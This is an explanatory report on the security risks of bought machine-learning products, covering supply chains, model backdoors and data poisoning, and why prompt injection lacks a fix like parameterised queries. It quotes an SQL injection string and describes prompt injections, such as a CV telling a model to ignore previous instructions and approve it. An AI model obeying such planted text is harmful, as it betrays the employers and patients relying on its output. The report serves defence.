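# Security risks of purchased machine-learning products

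## What an organisation buys when it buys machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a person wrote. Organisations use these models to filter email, score loan applications, read medical scans, answer customers and write software. Many of these organisations get their models from a vendor, which may be a company with a sales contract or a stranger who uploaded a file for free. Either way, the buyer did not train the model, cannot read it like source code, and bears the consequences if something in it is wrong.

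### Models, weights and training

A simple spam filter might have a vocabulary of 5,000 words and hold one number for each word, plus one starting number. These 5,001 numbers are the model's weights. To judge an email, the program adds the starting number to the weights of the listed words that occur in it. It then converts the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the starting number is −1.0, "urgent" has a weight of 1.1 and "invoice" has a weight of 0.8. An email with only those two listed words gets a sum of 0.9 and a spam probability of about 71 per cent. If the email also contains "meeting", with a weight of −1.5, the sum drops to −0.6 and the probability to about 35 per cent.

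A procedure called training set those weights; no person chose them. The developer starts every weight at zero, so the first email gets a spam probability of 0.5 whatever it contains. If a person has labelled that email as spam, which counts as 1, the error is 0.5. The training program multiplies the error by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result, 0.05, to the weight of every listed word in the email. After many thousands of labelled emails, words typical of spam have high weights and words typical of ordinary mail have low ones. The procedure cannot check whether a label is correct. If someone marks every email that mentions a certain company as harmless, the finished filter will tend to let that company's mail through.

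The same kind of procedure, on a far larger scale, produces a language model. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, the correct answer is the token that came next in an existing document, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

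Anyone can look up the spam filter's weight for "invoice" and see what it does. A large model passes its sums through many layers, and no single weight stands for a word or a rule. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" ones, such as weights. A reader can infer what a symbolic artefact does from its contents, but inspection alone does not reveal what a trained one does. This is true of most models on sale, though not of the toy filter.

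Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that only a few organisations do it. The rest adapt a finished model, called the base model. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the existing weights further on a smaller set of data. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a firm that fine-tunes a general model on hospital data to make an app that summarises doctors' appointments. Developers can also leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base model it was made for. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, average the weights of several models into one, or round the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each method produces a new model that inherits behaviour from the original model or models.

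Vendors use the word "model" more loosely in sales material. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a vendor's "model" is one learned model or a combination of learned and hand-written parts. The difference matters to a buyer because a filter around a model can block or rewrite its answers, so the product may behave quite differently from the model inside it.

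### Four forms of purchase

A hosted model runs on the vendor's machines, and the buyer sends it inputs over the internet. The buyer never holds the weights, even if it has paid to have them adapted. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider keeps the weights, runs the fine-tuned version on its own infrastructure and charges for each use. The vendor can therefore replace the model while the buyer's application is relying on it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months. That result is old, and some vendors now sell dated versions that stay fixed for a time, but the vendor still decides when to withdraw them.

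Other buyers get a model inside a larger product and may never learn which model it is. Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, sent work to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. Fireworks generated answers for Notion's assistant with open-weight models and also sorted users' queries for an analytics feature. In November 2026 Notion confirmed that intruders at Fireworks had taken chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). The transcripts contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords. Notion's own systems were intact, so a customer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

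Downloading weights gives the buyer a copy to keep. Many companies have moved to downloaded weights over the past year because Chinese open-weight models are often much cheaper than hosted ones, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Buyers of open weights usually get little of what went into the training, whereas open source, in the stricter usage, also covers the training code and data. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's note for corporate clients, adds that a company running its own copy must secure and monitor it, and may have no vendor to compensate it for harmful output. Some buyers pay a service such as Fireworks to run open weights for them, which gives them contractual protection and support but makes them depend on another company's machines again.

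The contract matters most when an organisation commissions a contractor to train a model. If it requires the contractor to hand over the weights, training data and training code, the buyer holds more than in any other form of purchase, but if the contractor only hosts the model, the buyer is in the same position as a customer of any other hosted model. In either case, the model is usually built on someone else's base model, because contractors seldom train large models from scratch.

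| Form of purchase | What the buyer holds | What the buyer can inspect | Who can change the model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | An access key and a contract | The answers to its own inputs | The vendor |
| Model inside a larger product | A licence for the product | The product's behaviour, seldom the model by itself | The product's vendor and that vendor's suppliers |
| Downloaded weights | A copy of the model | The file, the weights and the behaviour, but rarely the training data | The buyer, including by installing a new version |
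| Commissioned training | Whatever the contract obliges the contractor to deliver | At best the weights, the data and the training code | The buyer, or the contractor if it hosts the model |

### One product and its suppliers

Cursor, an American company, sells an AI-assisted code editor and has about 50,000 enterprise customers, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that writes software, and presented it as its own work without mentioning that it was a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer found out within hours by passing the editor's network traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's name there. The Decoder says employees of Kimi's developer discovered it. In both accounts,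 customers did not hear it first from Cursor. A co-founder conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog."

Cursor's technical report gives more of the model's history. Cursor both sells the application and fine-tuned the model. It chose Kimi K2.5 based on its own tests of coding ability and how efficiently the model ran, then continued training it on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good solutions. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Fireworks AI ran the model for the reinforcement learning, and Cursor sent it updated weights through shared cloud storage at every training step. Fireworks also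 supplied the commercial licence for Kimi.

Moonshot AI developed the base model behind Cursor, and Moonshot in turn relied on its own data sources. Developers of large models tend to describe such sources by category. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large language model, is fairly typical. It lists about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, scientific material, books and synthetic data, and refers readers to the previous model's report for most of the details. Nobody could identify a particular website from such a description. Other suppliers also contribute to these categories, including the data-labelling and synthetic-data services that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, &amp; Prevention* (2025) lists as intermediaries. Where synthetic data comes from another model, the product also depends on that model and how it was trained.

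Problems do pass down such chains. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators derive from Stable Diffusion, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all.

Cursor can therefore account for its own training of Composer 2, but it depends on Moonshot's disclosures for whatever the model learned before that. Cursor at least knew which base model it had, while vendors further down the market often cannot name theirs. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and 95 developers who build such models into software. Only 27.9 per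 cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the developers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40.0 per cent of publishers and 45.3 per cent of developers. To check which base model they had, most publishers relied on labels and descriptions on the site; 24.0 per cent of publishers and 14.7 per cent of developers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. About one in fifteen invited publishers and one in twenty invited developers took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

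Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Publishers can name the base model in a field that *modelDNA* (2026) describes as optional and unverified. The same paper cites an earlier count in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent. Tracing the ancestry of well-known models is possible but slow. *Model Maps* (2026) did it by hand for 15 model families, using the developers' public reports.

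The chain also includes companies that handle model weights but do no training themselves. One of them, Fireworks, suffered two breaches in the autumn of 2026. In the first, attackers reached customers' datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that the second breach came through Fireworks' cloud provider, and that Fireworks listed model weights among the exposed material. The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor, one of the affected customers, had given to Fireworks, and later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. These accounts describe stolen data and misused credentials, and give no sign that anyone altered a model. However, an intruder with write access to partly built models could have altered them, and the final buyer would have had little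 chance of noticing.

### Hidden model risk

A hidden model risk is a harmful property of a model that neither ordinary use nor the vendor's figures reveal. These risks differ in whether someone intended the harm and whether it lies in the model file or in the learned behaviour.

| | In the file | In the learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended it | Code in a model file that runs when a computer loads the file | A backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
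| Nobody intended it | A fault from a botched conversion, or an adapter packaged with the wrong base model | Errors on unusual inputs, leaked training data, or weakness against crafted inputs |

The question about intent concerns where the weakness came from, not who exploits it afterwards. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that a model will misjudge. For example, an attacker can change a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people see no difference, but the model labels it an ostrich. The attacker means harm, but the weakness arose in training without anyone planning it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) likewise distinguishes between evasion, deliberate manipulation of a model during training, and malicious software in a model file.

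Each question affects how a buyer might find the problem. Security tools can parse a model file and look for code that should not be there. Learned behaviour mostly appears when the model runs on inputs that bring it out. Behaviour planted on purpose is harder to find than an accidental fault, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A company that buys access to a hosted model never loads the model file, so malicious code in the file threatens the vendor's machines first, but the learned behaviour still reaches the company.

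Hidden model risk is only part of what can go wrong. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with access to a system will often find an ordinary intrusion more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, and the theft of Cursor's key fits that view. Organisations can draw on decades of security practice against ordinary intrusions. Which risks does that practice fail to cover when the program is a set of learned numbers? How many of those risks can a buyer discover by inspecting the model, testing it or questioning the vendor? What should the buyer do about the risk that remains?

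## Which software security practices carry over to models and which do not

Software developers have routine ways of keeping attackers out of their programs. Suppose a team builds an application that pays employees' expense claims and sends any claim above £500 to a manager. Before writing it, the team draws up a threat model, which lists who might attack the application, what they would want and where they could get in. A second programmer reads every code change before it goes into the product. Automated tests submit claims of £499, £500 and £501 and check that only the £501 claim goes to a manager.

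Other practices protect the program after it leaves the team. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions in a step called the build. If a build is reproducible, anyone with the same source code and tools gets an identical file, so an outsider can confirm that the program on sale came from the published source. When a researcher reports a security flaw, the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue and the vendor issues a patch, which replaces the faulty part.

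Ranjan Pal, Alok Kumar Rai and Bodhibrata Nag, three academics writing in Business Today, argue that such safeguards do not transfer to AI, because they assume that software is deterministic and open to inspection. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry coalition, also describes the security challenges of the AI supply chain as unique. Spelled out, the argument is that security practice relies on five premises about software and that models break all of them:

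1. A competent reader can work out what a program does from the program itself.
2. A specification settles what counts as a defect.
3. An outsider can rebuild the program and compare the result with what the vendor shipped.
4. A defect has a location, and a patch there changes little else.
5. The program keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes.

Conventional software does not always live up to these premises either, so each needs checking against how people actually buy and secure programs.

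### Reading behaviour from the artefact

Nobody can work out a large model's behaviour by reading its weights, but most buyers of conventional software cannot work out its behaviour by reading it either. Commercial vendors usually ship machine instructions and keep the source code private, so a company that buys a payroll package takes its contents on trust.

Even reading the source code might not reveal a backdoor. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognises when it is translating the login program and adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson also made the compiler insert both tricks whenever it translates a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. New copies of the compiler would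 still contain both tricks and add the password to the login program, even though the source code for both programs was clean. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code that you did not write entirely yourself.

However, his trick works only against people who read the source. An expert can still find the comparison with the secret password by examining the machine instructions, although this is slow. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, later developed an easier check. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect file. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the build is reproducible, the two files match.

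Buyers of conventional software can rely on other people to inspect the code. The vendor's engineers can read it, an auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement, and independent researchers take apart widely used products. The engineers who build a large model know what they trained it on and how, but like the buyer, they cannot trace its answers to rules in the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), a government agency, recommends techniques that make models easier to explain, such as measuring which parts of an input most influenced the output, but adds that the field is still evolving. These techniques are better at explaining an answer someone has already seen than at ruling out answers the model has not yet given.

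### What counts as a defect

If the expense application pays a £501 claim without the required approval from a manager, it is clearly defective. A missed spam email doesn't show that a spam filter sold as 98 per cent accurate is defective, because the vendor's promise allows for some errors. But mislabelled training emails may have made the filter favour one company. If one email in 500 mentions that company, the filter could misjudge all of them and still be 98 per cent accurate overall.

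But few conventional programs have a complete specification. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability can be a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy includes requirements that nobody wrote down, such as that a login page should not admit unauthorised users. The same reasoning applies to some models. A customer-service chatbot should not give out another customer's address, whether a model or a conventional program produces its answers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw in nearly the same words, but extends the policy from security to safety and other undesirable effects.

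Flaws that appear only some of the time are harder to deal with. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot might reveal the address in one attempt out of 40. OpenAI pays outsiders to report ways of misusing its products, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. That threshold makes reports manageable but does not measure danger, because an attacker who can send a thousand messages may be satisfied with a success rate of 1 per cent. OpenAI also requires clear steps to fix the problem and does not pay for suggestions that would only improve the product in general.

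Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that what they accept varied widely and was often unclear. Google, for example, divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name, or leave further details to a free-text field. To fix a flaw, a developer also needs to know the model's version and whether the person reporting it used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that the others did not consistently accept reports about flaws in models.

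The lack of a specification also makes testing harder. A tester who sees `amount > 500` in the source code knows to try values on either side of 500. A model's behaviour may change just as abruptly, but no line of code shows the tester where. A buyer can still write a partial specification that lists what the product must never do and test for those things, though the tests won't cover any harm the buyer did not think to list.

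### Rebuilding a model to check it

Two runs of the same training procedure on the same hardware can produce identical weights. The small spam filter described earlier starts with every weight at zero, so if a single processor works through the emails in a fixed order, it will produce the same 5,001 numbers every time. Pal, Rai and Nag claim, without giving a source, that two such runs produce different weights, which is wrong as a general statement.

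Large models differ between training runs for reasons that engineers understand. Their weights start at random values, and the training program shuffles the examples. Developers can easily repeat both steps by recording and reusing the seed, which is the starting value for the formula that normally generates a computer's "random" numbers. The effects of rounding are harder to repeat. If a calculator that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training spreads enormous sums over many processors, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary. The resulting tiny differences then grow during training.

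Developers can use settings in common training software to force a fixed order, but these tend to slow training. An exact match usually also requires the same type of chip and the same software versions. Training can therefore be repeatable if a developer plans for it and accepts the slowdown.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds for models in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries. The developer releases the components and build instructions, and the user builds the model from them and verifies it with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The guidance does not discuss rounding or the price of repeating the training. The advice is practical for a small model that a contractor trains on the buyer's own data, and the buyer can ask for the seeds and software versions along with the data and code. Hardly any buyer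 could afford to repeat the training of a model the size of Kimi K2.5, even if the vendor released the data.

A buyer can sometimes repeat just the last step in producing a model. Averaging several models or rounding a model's weights requires no training and little computation. Someone who has the original weights, the tool and its settings can repeat the operation and compare the result with the file the vendor supplied. A match shows that nobody tampered with the weights at that stage, but it doesn't verify the original model.

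Even a perfect rebuild provides less assurance for a model than for conventional software, because people can read a program's source code, but a model's training data may be trillions of words that nobody can read. If an attacker has poisoned that data, the rebuild will reproduce the effect exactly. A mismatch is also less informative. Unless the developer arranged for training to be repeatable, a mismatch is expected and is not evidence of tampering.

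### Patching and retraining

A programmer might fix the expense application by replacing one faulty comparison and leaving the rest of the code alone. The spam filter has no equivalent of that comparison. It gives an email containing "urgent", "invoice" and "meeting" a spam probability of 35 per cent, which is below the cut-off of 50 per cent, so the email gets through. If the email is spam, the developer can train the filter on it until the filter blocks it. With a step size of 0.1, this takes four rounds, which together add about 0.23 to the weight of each of the three words and raise the email's score to 52 per cent. The same training raises the score of a legitimate bill whose only listed word is "invoice" from 45 to 51 per cent, so the filter blocks that as well.

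A developer would normally mix old emails with the new one to limit the damage, but the emails still share weights. In a large model, many more behaviours share them, and the developer cannot list in advance which ones a correction will affect. The Australian guidance suggests fine-tuning a model or removing some of its weights to disrupt hidden malicious content, but warns that these methods often reduce performance. Updates to hosted models raise the same concern. Outsiders never learned which change to GPT-4 lowered its accuracy on prime numbers, so they could not tell whether the loss was a side effect of fixing something else. Conventional patches can also break things, and careful companies test them before installing them, but the buyer of a retrained model has no list of changed lines to narrow the testing.

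Vendors can change the software around a model more quickly than the model itself. If a hosted chatbot starts giving out credit card numbers, the vendor can add a filter that blocks any answer containing one, possibly within hours. The filter is ordinary code that engineers can read, test and remove if it causes trouble. For harms with a recognisable form, such filters offer most of the benefits of patching.

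In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C warns against relying on filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A filter also protects only the people whose requests pass through it. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the vendor's filter, and anyone who already has a copy keeps any flaw in it until they install a new version. In *No CVE, No Problem*, the security company Zafran expects that some AI weaknesses will never get a vendor patch, so customers will have to restrict what the model can do instead.

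### Why prompt injection has no equivalent fix

Many serious attacks on conventional software work by getting a program to treat data as instructions. The best known is SQL injection, named after the language in which applications put questions to databases. Say the expense application lets employees look up claims by surname. It inserts whatever the user types into a prepared sentence and sends the database `SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname, and the database receives:

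`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database parses the rest as part of the instruction. Because 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition, and the attacker sees everyone's claims.

Parameterised queries stop this by sending the query and the value separately. The application first sends the query with a gap in it, such as `SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?`. The database engine interprets this as an instruction to find the rows whose surname equals the value in the gap. It uses the value only after it has finished interpreting instructions, so it treats all of the attacker's text, including the quotation marks, as a surname. The search finds nothing because no employee has that surname. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so it works even against wordings that nobody has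 seen before.

Prompt injection looks similar at first. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that gives a language model a candidate's CV and tells it to score whether the CV meets the job requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

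A parameterised query sends the instruction first and the data later. The system cannot separate the instruction from the CV in this way, because the software turns both into tokens in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate the next token. No separate component reads the instructions first and treats the rest as data. Developers can put markers around the CV, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training can make the model more likely to follow them, and David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking data in this way makes attacks harder. The model may still ignore the markers, whereas the database enforces its rule on every query.

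David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. This judgement is about current language models, and someone could yet design one that reliably separates instructions from data. The decline of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, offers some encouragement. But web developers only had to make proper use of a database engine that could already separate queries from values, whereas developers of language models would have to invent the equivalent.

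In the meantime, they can build the separation outside the model. In a 2025 design from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, one model plans the steps using only the user's request, and a second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted text. A hidden sentence in an email then cannot add a step such as forwarding the whole inbox. Another rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. While it reads a stranger's email, an assistant should have no access to tools that the stranger may not use.

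These designs limit what a deceived model can do, but they do not stop the deception. In the recruitment example, the candidate wants only a high score, and giving scores is the model's job, so removing its tools would not help. The employer would have to check the scores another way or not use a language model for the task, which is what David C suggests for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

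### Whether model flaws should get CVE identifiers

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each software flaw an identifier. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Companies rely on them to match known flaws with the software they run and to check whether they have installed the fix. People have disagreed for several years about whether the catalogue should also cover models.

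In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues against assigning CVEs to models. It proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no. Any model will misjudge some crafted inputs or reveal something about its training data, so a CVE for one model would only repeat what experts know about all of them. In NVIDIA's view, the fixable mistake is in the application that exposes the model without access controls or monitoring. NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because they are a distinct object that people can track.

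NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in a rule that spares model publishers. It also overstates how uniform model flaws are. If a model recites patient records because its developer forgot to remove them from the training data, other models do not share that flaw, and everyone using that version would want to know about it. The application also cannot always correct a model's flaws, as prompt injection shows.

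The other camp wants to extend existing security practice to AI. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. Customers could then keep their current processes, though security vendors would benefit too.

The CVE Program has leaned towards NVIDIA's view but has not settled the question. In December 2024 a board member urged it to set limits for AI before outside organisations did (CVE Program, 2024). A survey by its AI working group the following month produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

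In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI, but it dealt mainly with the large number of reports from people using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Participants reached no clear consensus on how far the programme should change. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by the time of Cybersecurity Dive's report, so the people who would assign identifiers to model flaws already have a heavy workload.

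The rules for vulnerability identifiers that took effect on 25 August 2026 could cover some model flaws and exclude others. They allow an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, which could cover a model with a backdoor. They advise against one when someone only bypasses an inherently imperfect detection method, which would rule out many ways of getting past a chatbot's filter. Under the rules, issuers should also accept a supplier's own finding that its product has a vulnerability. A model vendor that wanted to declare a flaw in its weights would therefore have a good chance of getting an identifier, while an outsider who reported the same flaw against the vendor's wishes would have to argue for one.

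Applications built on models do get identifiers for prompt-related flaws. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists one for a flaw in versions of a Salesforce programming tool before 1.11.6. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes another, from August 2026, for an Amazon toolkit in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent. Upgrading the toolkit fixes the consent step, which is ordinary code, but does not make the underlying model harder to fool.

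Several groups are building alternatives for flaws in the models themselves. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, which lets a researcher send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. This is useful because some attacks work on many models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, is consulting on a severity scale for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Zafran advises companies to keep their own register of AI weaknesses until there is a common standard. A buyer learns very little from finding no entry for a model in the CVE catalogue, since most model flaws would not be listed there.

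### What carries over intact

Security measures that do not depend on a program's internal workings, such as threat modelling, apply to models unchanged. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools the model can use. The team can do this without understanding how the model works internally. If the expense application uses a model to read receipts, the team can assume that an attacker controls the amount the model reports, and check what the application would then pay.

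Access control matters as much for machine-learning products as for other software. Pal, Rai and Nag describe a typical system that looks for suspicious nodules in chest scans at 200 hospitals. A threshold in a small configuration file determines which scans the system flags. Without touching the model, someone could raise the threshold and cause the hospitals to miss cancers, or lower it and swamp the radiologists with false alarms. The automated pipeline that delivers updates is just as sensitive, because an intruder there could replace the model at every hospital. Both the file and the pipeline are conventional software, so the vendor can restrict who changes them, have a second person review each change and keep a log.

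Models also depend on a lot of third-party code. Pal, Rai and Nag cite a representative AI system built from about 50 open-source projects, which brought in around 12,000 packages and 400 million lines of code. In early 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to models, and the release stole cloud credentials from the systems that installed it. The standard precautions apply, which are to keep an inventory of packages, fix the version of each one, and install security updates after testing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends treating models as software artefacts too, by recording their versions and sources and checking the vendor's signature.

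The inventory needs a few entries that package managers do not record, so somebody has to add them by hand. One is which base model each adapter belongs to. Another is which model converted a company's documents into the lists of numbers that many companies use to let employees search by meaning. If the company replaces that model but keeps the old lists, the search still runs without an error message, but the results get worse.

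Isolation limits the damage when other measures fail. A buyer can run a downloaded model without administrator rights, with read-only files and only the network connections it needs. With a hosted model, the buyer can restrict the application that receives the answers. These limits work equally well against accidental faults, backdoors and successful prompt injections. They help little when the answer itself does the harm, as when a model that reads chest scans misses a tumour.

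## What secure model development requires and how far vendors practise it

A buyer can isolate a model and restrict its tools, but only the vendor controls the data and machines that produce it. Two sets of guidance describe what a careful vendor does with them. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the general software advice of NIST, the US government's standards institute. The second set began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and became a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by the standards body ETSI.

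The two overlap a great deal, so both can be illustrated by the firm mentioned earlier, which fine-tunes a general model on hospital data and sells an app for summarising doctors' appointments.

### What a careful vendor does at each stage

Secure development starts with the data. Booth and colleagues recommend that vendors check for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, trace the origin of each dataset and list those of unknown origin. ETSI adds that records of public data should give at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. Vendors may need these records later, because ETSI expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, if at all. If attackers are reported to have controlled a medical website from 3 to 9 March and filled it with false dosages, a vendor with proper records can check whether its copy dates from that week, while one that noted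 only "medical web text" cannot tell whether it is affected.

The machines used for training hold both the hospital data and the unfinished model. Booth and colleagues recommend separating these machines from other systems, giving people and programs only the access they need, and watching for unexpected changes to stored models. Staff should have only indirect access to the weights, so that an engineer can send the model inputs through a program but cannot open or copy the file. The firm can also require two people to approve any change to the weights and record a checksum after each training run. If an intruder later altered the weights, they would no longer match the checksum, unless the intruder had replaced that too. These measures address intrusions like the one at Fireworks. They don't address harmful behaviour that the model learned from its data, because the checksum is recorded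 after training and would match the poisoned weights.

Before release, the vendor attacks its own product. Testers might hide a sentence in an appointment transcript that tells the model to leave out the patient's allergies, then check whether the summary mentions them. Booth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the vendor retrains the model or adds data. ETSI requires a security test before release but only recommends using independent testers. It also requires companies that build on someone else's released model to repeat the evaluations themselves. Neither ETSI nor NIST sets a pass mark or a minimum number of attempts, so a vendor can say it tested its model whether it tried 20 attacks or 20,000. Booth and colleagues also tell vendors to scan every model for backdoors, but this helps only if the scanner can detect them.

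For each release, the firm needs to keep the weights, the name and version of the base model, a description of the training, and a log of changes to the system prompt, the standing instruction that the app gives the model before each transcript. If summaries start leaving out allergies in June, the firm can compare the versions, look for the change responsible and go back to the May release. Booth and colleagues give archiving a low priority. That may suit a vendor with more urgent security work, but a buyer investigating a harmful answer needs to know which version produced it.

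Outsiders also need a way to report flaws. ETSI requires vendors to publish a clear policy for this, and Booth and colleagues want the policy to cover the model as well as the code. ETSI requires security updates only "where possible", which is realistic because models are hard to patch. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the companies that run the system, and they must tell their users. This requirement would help buyers more than most of the others, because a vendor that follows it discloses known weaknesses without being asked.

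Even a vendor that did all this could not vouch for everything in its product. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that tracking becomes difficult once training and fine-tuning begin, and ask vendors to document which parts their secure practices do not cover. ETSI warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after the vendor applies its controls. The hospital app's biggest gap would be the base model, which another developer trained.

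### Where the guidance stands

The NIST and UK government guidance is voluntary. NIST published its document in July 2024 under an executive order that President Trump revoked the following January, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, a web page last updated in April 2026, still lists it as final. NIST is also revising the general framework on which the document is based. It released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but on 13 April the web page still listed version 1.1 as current. Under the draft, vendors should test updates properly and preferably let customers control them. Customer control would be a big change for hosted models, which vendors can now replace when they like.

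NIST is also preparing more detailed security controls for AI. The set for AI developers was still a proposal in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST renamed the project that month to comply with an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so buyers may find the same work under either name.

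The UK technology department (DSIT) reported in its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* that 80 per cent of the 123 responses to its consultation supported its plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. Supporting a voluntary code commits a company to little, so this is not evidence of what companies do. DSIT (2025) published the code in January 2025 and promised to update it later to match the standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2025) announced a first version with 13 principles that April and adopted the full European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicted. To meet the standard, a vendor must follow every provision marked "shall", but not those marked "should", which are recommendations.

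### What surveys and outside checks have found

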